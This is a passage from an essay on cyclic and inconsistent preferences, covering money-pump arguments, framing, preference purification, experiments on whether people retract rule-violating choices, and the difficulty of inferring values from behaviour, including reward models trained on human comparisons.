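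If he fails, she loses $1. If he succeeds, she gains $4 on the first ticket but loses $5 on the second, which she sells for $10 because that seems fair to her at 50% confidence. She loses $1 either way. Yet it is reasonable for her to expect that the salesman might mislead her. Rabinowicz concludes that we have to ask whether an attitude is well-grounded as well as what it leads to. If Mr. S has good reasons for each of his comparisons, the fact that he could be exploited may not be enough to show that they are irrational.

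Both comparisons fit a present-biased person better than they fit Mr. S. The husband and wife want different things, and Hannah expects her judgement to get worse. Rabinowicz himself notes that a person with cyclic preferences expects no such change. Mr. S's earlier and later selves agree about every pair of jobs, so the conflict between them can only come from the cycle. But Rabinowicz's more general point still stands. The pump shows that someone with all three preferences can lose money, but a person who thinks each preference correctly reflects the value of rank and money could accept that risk as a consequence of seeing the options accurately.

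### States and histories

A different objection is that going round a cycle does no harm in itself. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, the blogger nostalgebraist assumes that everything a person cares about is part of the state she is in. If Mr. S goes from one job to the next and back to the first, he is in exactly the state he started in. He can't be worse off, even after ten thousand rounds, because nothing he cares about has changed.

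If someone with cyclic preferences among jobs also cares about money, his state must include how much he has. After three trades he has the same job but $75 less, so he is not back in his original state. He is worse off only because he can't get the $75 back, which is a fact about the world that he can take into account. If he plans ahead, he will refuse to complete the cycle. According to nostalgebraist, the money pump works only on someone who always moves to whichever neighbouring state he prefers.

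Someone who never moves to a state they like less would do badly with transitive preferences too. Suppose Hannah is like this, and would rather be at a friend's house than at home, and rather be at home than on a crowded bus. If the bus is the only way to get there, she will never visit her friend. On this view, people with cyclic preferences get into trouble because they fail to plan, not because their preferences are cyclic.

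This is a good objection to Davidson and colleagues' version of the pump. But in the versions by Rabinowicz and Gustafsson, Mr. S does plan, and he still pays. Those versions assume that planning means predicting his later choices from his preferences. If it means picking the best path and following it, he needs to be resolute and to have some way to decide which path is best. In a footnote, nostalgebraist concedes that cyclic preferences may not give him a way to decide, and suggests that this could be the real reason to avoid them. That is close to Davidson and colleagues' first argument.

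In the discussion below the post, one commenter answers that preferences properly apply to whole histories of the world, not to its state at a particular time. Someone who always wants to move on to the next of three cities, and gladly pays the fare, need not have cyclic preferences. She may just prefer a life of constant travel to a settled one, in which case her fares buy the life she wants.

In reply, nostalgebraist doubts that decision theory is about preferences between complete histories. Nobody chooses between complete histories, and few people have an immediate preference between them. People work out such preferences, if at all, from how they feel about particular events. If any ranking of histories is allowed, the theory also places little constraint on choices, and money pumps become irrelevant.

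The commenter uses an example about shirts to distinguish preferences that change over time from cyclic preferences. Suppose Hannah likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. Nobody is exploiting her, because each time she gets the shirt she wants for that day. Now suppose that for next Monday she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. She has a ticket for a red shirt that day. She exchanges it for a yellow ticket, exchanges that for a green one, and then pays $1 to get the red ticket back. Compared with keeping the red ticket all along, the only difference that matters to her is that she has $1 less.

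The example shows that people can be exploited even when their preferences apply to histories, provided that, like Hannah, they don't care about the trades themselves. If Hannah foresaw the trades, she could stop early, but the scheme in which Mr. S pays at the start to end the offers would work with tickets as well as jobs. She would pay $1 to keep the red ticket and hear no more offers.

The exchange settles less than it may seem to about people who are rarely offered such trades. Someone who keeps changing jobs, cities or hobbies does not necessarily have cyclic preferences, even if every move costs her money. She may like variety, or like different things at different times. To find a cycle, one would have to ask her to compare the same options with their dates fixed, as with next Monday's shirt.

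### How finely to divide outcomes

If histories can differ in any detail, a cycle is easy to explain away. Davidson and colleagues did this for cases where a person's opinion of an option changes with time. They counted the option today and the option tomorrow as different alternatives, which removes the cycle. Mr. S could go further and say that being a full professor after turning down $6,000 is a different outcome from being one after turning down $5,500. His three preferences would then involve more than three outcomes and would form an ordinary ranking.

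But we could make any pattern of choices count as consistent by describing the outcomes so finely that the person never faced the same one twice. If such descriptions were always allowed, the requirement that preferences be transitive would rule out nothing.

John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. His example is a man who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to going mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. The man explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have visited Rome. Since it is reasonable to care about cowardice, staying at home instead of mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome, so his preferences are not cyclic.

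Gustafsson uses a similar rule and adds a further test. The man may reasonably care about the cowardice, not merely about which alternative he turned down. One could therefore ask him to choose between mountaineering and staying at home when staying would not be cowardly. If he still prefers mountaineering, his preferences really are cyclic, and someone could exploit them.

To apply Broome's rule, we must already know which differences a person may reasonably care about, and people disagree about that, so the case against cycles is less formal than it looks. Gustafsson says that nobody may reasonably care, for its own sake, about whether someone has used her as a money pump. But many people would rather lose more than $25 than pay a cynical department head to leave them alone, and that doesn't seem obviously less reasonable than caring about cowardice. If Mr. S feels this way, making the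 payment is worse for him than losing $25, and he may refuse. His preferences would still be cyclic, but the department head would need a different scheme to profit from them.

The rule also affects what we can conclude from the cycles in experiments. A participant who compared gambles for small sums had little reason to care which gamble she had just rejected, so redescribing the outcomes would be a poor defence of her choices. But when people choose between jobs, holidays or ways of spending an evening, what they turn down can affect what the choice means to them and to others, and an apparent cycle may disappear once they explain their reasons.

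### One act under two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that descriptions can matter even when the outcome is the same. In the Greek legend, Agamemnon's fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. As Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, summarises the case, Bermúdez makes two claims about Agamemnon:

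- He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez nevertheless thinks Agamemnon is not irrational, and calls preferences like his quasi-cyclical. If Bermúdez is right, it can be rational to violate extensionality, the principle that a person's preferences should not depend on how the outcomes are described.

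The word "quasi" is needed because the definition of strict preference rules out a true cycle of two outcomes, in which someone prefers each outcome to the other at the same time. Bermúdez's claim makes sense only if preferences apply to outcomes under particular descriptions.

Lau denies that Agamemnon has conflicting preferences about this particular act. Someone who says she prefers coffee to tea usually means other things being equal, so she can consistently choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. Likewise, Agamemnon may prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter, other things being equal, but other things are not equal when Artemis demands the murder. Both claims about him can therefore be true while he has a single preference about what to do that day.

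A related reply is that each of the two claims concerns only some aspects of the outcome. The sacrifice is better than staying in port with respect to piety and the fleet, but worse with respect to Agamemnon's daughter. Hannah's three criteria also ranked her evenings differently, and that alone didn't make her preferences cyclic. Agamemnon still has to combine these aspects into an overall ranking, as Hannah had to combine her criteria.

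Agamemnon can also replace the one-sided descriptions, "following Artemis's will" and "murdering my daughter", with a complete one, and ask himself whether to kill his daughter, as Artemis demands, so that the fleet can sail. If he has an answer, it is a better guide to his preference than either one-sided description. If he doesn't, he has a gap in his preferences. Bermúdez might object that no description is neutral, since he thinks reasons always depend on a frame, but Agamemnon only needs a description that mentions everything he knows to be relevant. Lau adds that if all reasons depend on frames, then presumably so does whether a decision is rational, which makes it unclear what Bermúdez is claiming when he calls Agamemnon rational.

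Bermúdez also applies his view to self-control. Hannah might resist the films by thinking of the finished report as the result of an evening when she didn't give in. Lau doubts that thoughts about virtue move people much when they are tempted. If such thoughts do move Hannah, he says, resisting was always part of what she would get by working, and she had undervalued the report before. His reply is plausible if the new description draws her attention to something she already cared about.

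Lau accepts that framing can be rational in another way. People who think they can improve their intelligence may do better at a difficult project. If so, a person can reasonably take on the project with that attitude and refuse it without that attitude. But the attitude affects how the project turns out, so the person is choosing between different outcomes, and extensionality still holds.

Suppose Agamemnon kept both preferences while knowing that they concerned the same act. He has decided on the sacrifice. A priest reminds him that it is murder, and he pays a little to cancel it. The priest then reminds him that he is defying Artemis, and he pays a little to reinstate it. It takes only two trades to leave him where he started with less money. This kind of exploitation is also much more common than the department head's. People seldom meet anyone who can sell them the same job twice, but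 advertisers, politicians and friends choose how to describe things to them every day. People can avoid being exploited this way by comparing both descriptions before deciding.

### Whether a person with a cycle has reason to break it

Losing the money is less obviously bad from Mr. S's own point of view than all these arguments assume. He prefers his original job to the same job with $75 less. But he also prefers each job he moved to over the one before, even after paying for the move. These three preferences form a cycle with his preference for keeping the $75, and nothing in the cycle identifies any one of the four as the mistake. He could condemn the trades because they cost him $75, or decide that losing $75 can't be so bad, since he got there by a series of improvements.

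The same difficulty arises with prices. Suppose Hannah is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If she accepted everything these judgements imply, she would have to regard $1 and $2 as equally good. By making further swaps, she could end up with almost any combination of apples and money while thinking herself no worse off. She could then place any value she liked on a plan to make her preferences more consistent, or on a plan to make them less consistent.

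Real people don't reason like this. Someone with one odd pair of prices doesn't conclude that all sums of money are equally good, just as someone with two contradictory beliefs doesn't go on to believe everything. People hold some preferences much more firmly than others. Nearly everyone would rather have $75 than not, other things being equal, and would keep that preference on reflection. Mr. S's view that $500 matters less than a step in rank is probably much less firm. So he does have a reason of his own to revise the cycle, but it comes from how firmly he holds each preference, not from the cycle alone.

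A money pump doesn't show which preference he should give up. He could decide that rank is worth $500 a step and take the full professorship, or that it is worth less and take the assistant one. Someone who is sure of all three comparisons would have to abandon something she cares about to become consistent. If she is unlikely to face the trades, she may reasonably think that protection against them isn't worth that loss. Gustafsson could reply that his argument was never about whether consistency is useful. But she could accept that her preferences fall short of an ideal and still ask why she should try to meet it.

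She has a better reason if she has to choose from all three options at once, which happens far more often than a series of trades. Mr. S can take only one job. He can't decide which from his three preferences alone, and unless he treats the jobs as equally good, he will have to reconsider how much rank and money matter to him. Tversky's students had less reason to reconsider, because he only asked them to choose between two college applicants at a time.

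## Inferring values from inconsistent behaviour

Suppose Hannah and her colleague Ruth both watch films tonight, for 8 units of pleasure, instead of working on reports worth 10 units tomorrow. Tonight each values her report at 7.5. Hannah discounts anything that isn't immediate by a quarter, however long the delay (β = 0.75, δ = 1). Ruth discounts by a quarter for each day of waiting (β = 1, δ = 0.75). Many economists would say that Hannah has made a mistake and Ruth has not. That judgement needs further support, since they made the same choice for the same rewards.

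### Subtracting the mistakes

One possible support is that people have consistent preferences underneath their errors. Economists who take this view treat departures from the standard theory as mistakes, and try to work out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. To correct for present bias, economists usually set β to 1 and keep δ. Hannah then values the report at 10, so she would have done better to work. Ruth already has β = 1, so her preferences stay the same.

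In the recipe's favour, the purified preference is the one Hannah already has whenever neither reward is close. But she would be just as consistent if she kept the evening's preference and gave up the morning's. She would then have β = 1 and δ = 0.75, like Ruth, who prefers the films however far off they are. Anyone who agrees with Sidgwick that timing gives no reason to care less would want to correct Ruth too, so consistency alone can't determine whose impatience is a mistake.

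Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes a dualistic model of the person, in which a rational agent sits inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Economists describe the shell in detail but assume the inner agent is rational, without any psychology to explain how it forms its preferences. The objection is strongest where there is no right answer for reasoning to reach. People who misjudged the value of $50 shrunk by 4% twelve times made an arithmetic error, so there was a correct answer. But even with perfect attention, memory and arithmetic, Hannah might still want to work when she thinks about it in the morning and want films at eight.

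*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is reasoning well, from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. An economist who relies on structural rationality can look for a coherent set of preferences without supposing that an inner agent already holds them. This answers the psychological objection, but there is usually more than one way to make preferences coherent. Hannah can break her cycle of preferences among films, bed and report at any of three places, and an economist who breaks it for her needs a reason to choose one.

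### Ranking options only where choices agree

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank a person's options from her choices, without reconstructing hidden preferences. They rank x above y only if she never chooses y when x is available, however the choice is timed or presented. Where her choices conflict, they leave the options unranked.

For example, if Hannah's β is 0.75, she abandons her plan to write the report only if the films are worth between 7.5 and 10. In that range, neither option ranks above the other. Outside it, she makes the same choice in advance and on the night, so the option she chooses ranks higher.

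The method also can't produce a cycle. If it ranked films above bed, bed above the report, and the report above films, Hannah could never choose anything when all three were available. Suppose she has those preferences between pairs, and picks films when all three are available. The method then ranks films above bed and bed above the report. But it leaves films and the report unranked, because she chooses the report when those are the only two options and films when bed is also available. The ranking is therefore not transitive.

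But this method gives no guidance in the cases where people most want it. The more conflicts researchers find, the fewer options they can rank. If an arbitrary number can move the most Hannah will pay for a keyboard from $20 to $50, the method does not rank the keyboard against any sum in between. Bernheim and Rangel would narrow such gaps by discarding choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood what she was choosing. That is reasonable when someone has misread a price. But Hannah knows exactly what she is choosing at eight o'clock, so discarding her choice would require a separate argument that her impatience is a defect.

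### Asking people which choices they would take back

People can also judge their own inconsistencies. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly students. The researchers first offered them rules that, if accepted, would make some choices for them. Someone who accepted transitivity, for example, and then picked lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to produce violations of such rules. Finally, they saw each case in which they had broken a rule they had accepted, and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone.

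The other five rules were these:

- **Irrelevant alternatives:** if you pick p from p, q and r, you also pick it from p and q.
- **Dominance:** you pick a lottery that gives a better chance of exceeding any given amount.
- **Independence:** if you pick p over q, you still do so when both are mixed in the same proportion with r.
- **Branch independence:** if two mixtures share a part, replacing that part in both doesn't change your choice.
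- **Consistency:** if you pick p over q once, you always do.

| Rule | People who accepted it | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
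| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |

Across all six rules, people changed their choices in 47% of violations, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Accepting a rule did not make them better at following it. They broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some participants might have accepted any rule an experimenter offered. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you pick p over q and q over r, you pick r over p". Only about 11% of people accepted these. When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices by changing only one of the two, they kept the rule and changed their choices 79% of the time for ordinary rules, but only 36% of the time for opposite rules.

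In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these data one rule at a time, accounting for each person having given several answers. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only rules for which people clearly corrected their choices more often than for the opposite rule. The comparison for consistency had little chance of showing a difference, because only 5% of people had accepted the opposite rule. Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. On average, people who had broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The original data showed a difference in the same direction, but the figure for the ordinary rule was 71%. The online participants may have been paying less attention, since 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, which means at least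 29% accepted both.

The rules did much worse under a different design. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the absurd opposites, which they thought might have made the ordinary rules look attractive. They also displayed the lotteries in ways that let people see what they might regret. In one pair, both lotteries had a 20% chance of paying €30, and the better one had a 38% chance of paying nothing, against 42% for the other. But anyone who took the better one had a 20% chance of getting nothing when the other would have paid €30. At the end, everyone could revise all their choices, including people who had declined the rules.

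Only 68% of the 237 people in the main analysis accepted transitivity at the start. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person eventually accepted the rule and followed it, and as intentional if the person eventually declined the rule and still broke it. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional. Intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for transitivity, but not for dominance.

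Each design probably favours its own conclusion. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their choices only if they had accepted a rule, which left out those most likely to reject it. Herweg and colleagues counted people as breaking a rule intentionally if they had declined it at the start and then changed nothing, although they may only have wanted to make their own choices, or not bothered to revise them. Still, many people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment did take back intransitive choices, and some in Herweg and colleagues' experiment could have done so but did not. Tversky's student, who called the rule behind his cycles reasonable, may not have been unusual.

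Reconsidering their choices can also make people more consistent when nobody mentions a rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, then showed them which of their choices conflicted. On average, the students' revised choices satisfied almost all the principles being tested better than their original ones had.

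All these experiments were about risk. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest using their method to study time consistency, but that would raise a problem that lotteries do not. They assume that a revised choice is a better guide to what a person wants because she has more information when she makes it. Hannah would probably take back last night's film in the morning, but at eight that evening she might take back the morning's plan, with the same information. The researchers would therefore partly determine which choice counted as the mistake by deciding when to ask.

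### Different values behind the same acts

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this kind of difficulty is general. They studied how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any observer. They model a person as a reward function R, which describes what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour π if p(R) = π.

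Three such pairs fit Hannah, who plans to write the report and then watches films:

| Value of films | Value of report | How she turns values into choices | A day ahead | On the night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | Multiplies whatever isn't immediate by 0.75 and takes the higher | 6 against 7.5: report | 8 against 7.5: films |
| 8 | 7.5 | Multiplies distant pleasures, but not the benefits of work, by 0.75 and takes the higher | 6 against 7.5: report | 8 against 7.5: films |
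| −8 | −10 | Multiplies as in the first row and takes the lower | −6 against −7.5: report | −8 against −7.5: films |

In the first row, Hannah values the report more and makes her mistake at eight o'clock, while in the second she values films more and makes her mistake in the morning, when she underrates a pleasure that is still a day away. Improving the films or the report wouldn't tell us which row is right, as long as the report's value in the second row stays at three quarters of its value in the first. Seeing her hand the television remote to a neighbour wouldn't tell us either, because that is a sensible precaution if the first row is right and part of her planning error if the second is.

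In the third row, every value is reversed and she pursues what she dislikes. The reversed pair fits her behaviour whenever the original does. To see this, let −p be the planner that does with any values what p would do with their negatives. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. More generally, any values fit any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the values and produce the behaviour regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

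Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify Hannah's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the values. By that measure, one of the simplest explanations is that Hannah values nothing and just does what she does. Another is that she values each thing she does at 1 and everything else at 0, and always gets what she wants. Both are close to the shortest possible, because any explanation has to generate her behaviour and these include almost nothing else. Reversing all the signs also adds very little to the program.

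The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and present it as a conjecture. Even without this step, we can't use simplicity to distinguish the first row of the table from the third.

They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree. For example, nobody would seriously propose that Hannah hates both films and reports and always picks the one she hates more. Setting β to 1 and trusting revised choices over original ones are also normative assumptions. Hannah's remarks are behaviour too, so "I wish I'd written the report" is evidence of what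 she values only if we assume that people's regrets are a better guide than their choices. That may well be true, but arguing for it requires a view about which of a person's attitudes should be treated as authoritative.

### A person with two discount rates

Even if we knew exactly what Hannah cared about at every moment, we would still have to decide which moment's concerns to act on. Armstrong illustrates this in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* with a person who discounts short-term rewards much faster than long-term ones. The person's discounting restarts each day, so whatever is available that day gets full weight.

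Suppose that a pleasure loses half its weight with each day of delay, while a lasting benefit loses a tenth. An evening of films gives Hannah 12 units of pleasure, and an evening on the report gives her 10 units of lasting benefit. Tonight she compares 12 with 10 and watches films. For tomorrow night she compares 6 with 9 and plans to work, but when tomorrow comes she compares 12 with 10 again. Unlike β, these discount rates depend on the kind of reward, so there is no single number to set to 1. Armstrong considers three ways to make her consistent:

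- **Freeze today's weights.** For an evening ten days away, films now count for 0.012 and the report for 3.5. If Hannah keeps those weights when the day comes, it would take about 300 evenings of films to outweigh one on the report. She would all but give up films.
- **Discount both at the same rate.** Films then beat the report by 12 to 10 however far off the evening is. Hannah would be consistent, but she would never plan to work.
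- **Preserve the life she leads.** If good films turn up twice a week and she usually gives in, she could choose weights that still let her watch about twice a week, but on the evenings when work matters least.

A commenter on the post replies that freezing is correct by definition, since anyone designing her future self would want it to share her present values. But Hannah could make the same argument tomorrow and freeze different weights. Armstrong's third approach seems closer to how people think about their indulgences, but it depends on how Hannah sees herself. She will want to be rid of films if she regards them as a vice and to keep them if she regards them as part of who she is, and we can't tell from her discount rates which view she holds.

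### Learning from people's comparisons

Developers of language models face a practical version of this problem. They commonly ask people to compare pairs of responses, fit a reward model that gives each response a single score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. They usually assume that people prefer response i to response j with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two responses' scores.

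Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce a cycle of preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, in which people prefer the first to the second two times in three, the second to the third just as often, and the third to the first just as often. To fit these figures, each response would have to score log 2 higher than the one it beats. The differences around the cycle would then add up to 3 log 2, but they must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and wrongly predicts that people are evenly divided on each pair.

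However, everyone in Dong and colleagues' model has an ordinary utility function, with some random variation. The cycles appear when developers pool the answers of people who disagree, as they do in the majority vote among Hannah's three criteria. A cycle in pooled data is therefore not evidence that any one person's preferences are cyclic.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single number but adds a second component that can represent cycles. This improved results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23% with one small model. The extra component seems to capture something useful, but the gain does not show whether the cycles come from individuals, from disagreement between people or from careless answers. A developer would still have to decide whether to follow a cycle or correct it.

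People may also make poor choices because they are still finding out what they like, as when someone tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. If her average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero, the observer can do well by guessing that her latest choice is the best one, but can't work out how much better it is. If she instead chooses an option more often the more valuable she thinks it is, and her estimates approach the truth quickly enough, the observer can recover the values too, once their overall level is fixed.

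Both results depend on an assumption about how her behaviour relates to her values, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. They also depend on her improving. If Hannah values the report more but gives in every night for years, an observer who relies on her latest choice will conclude that she values films more.
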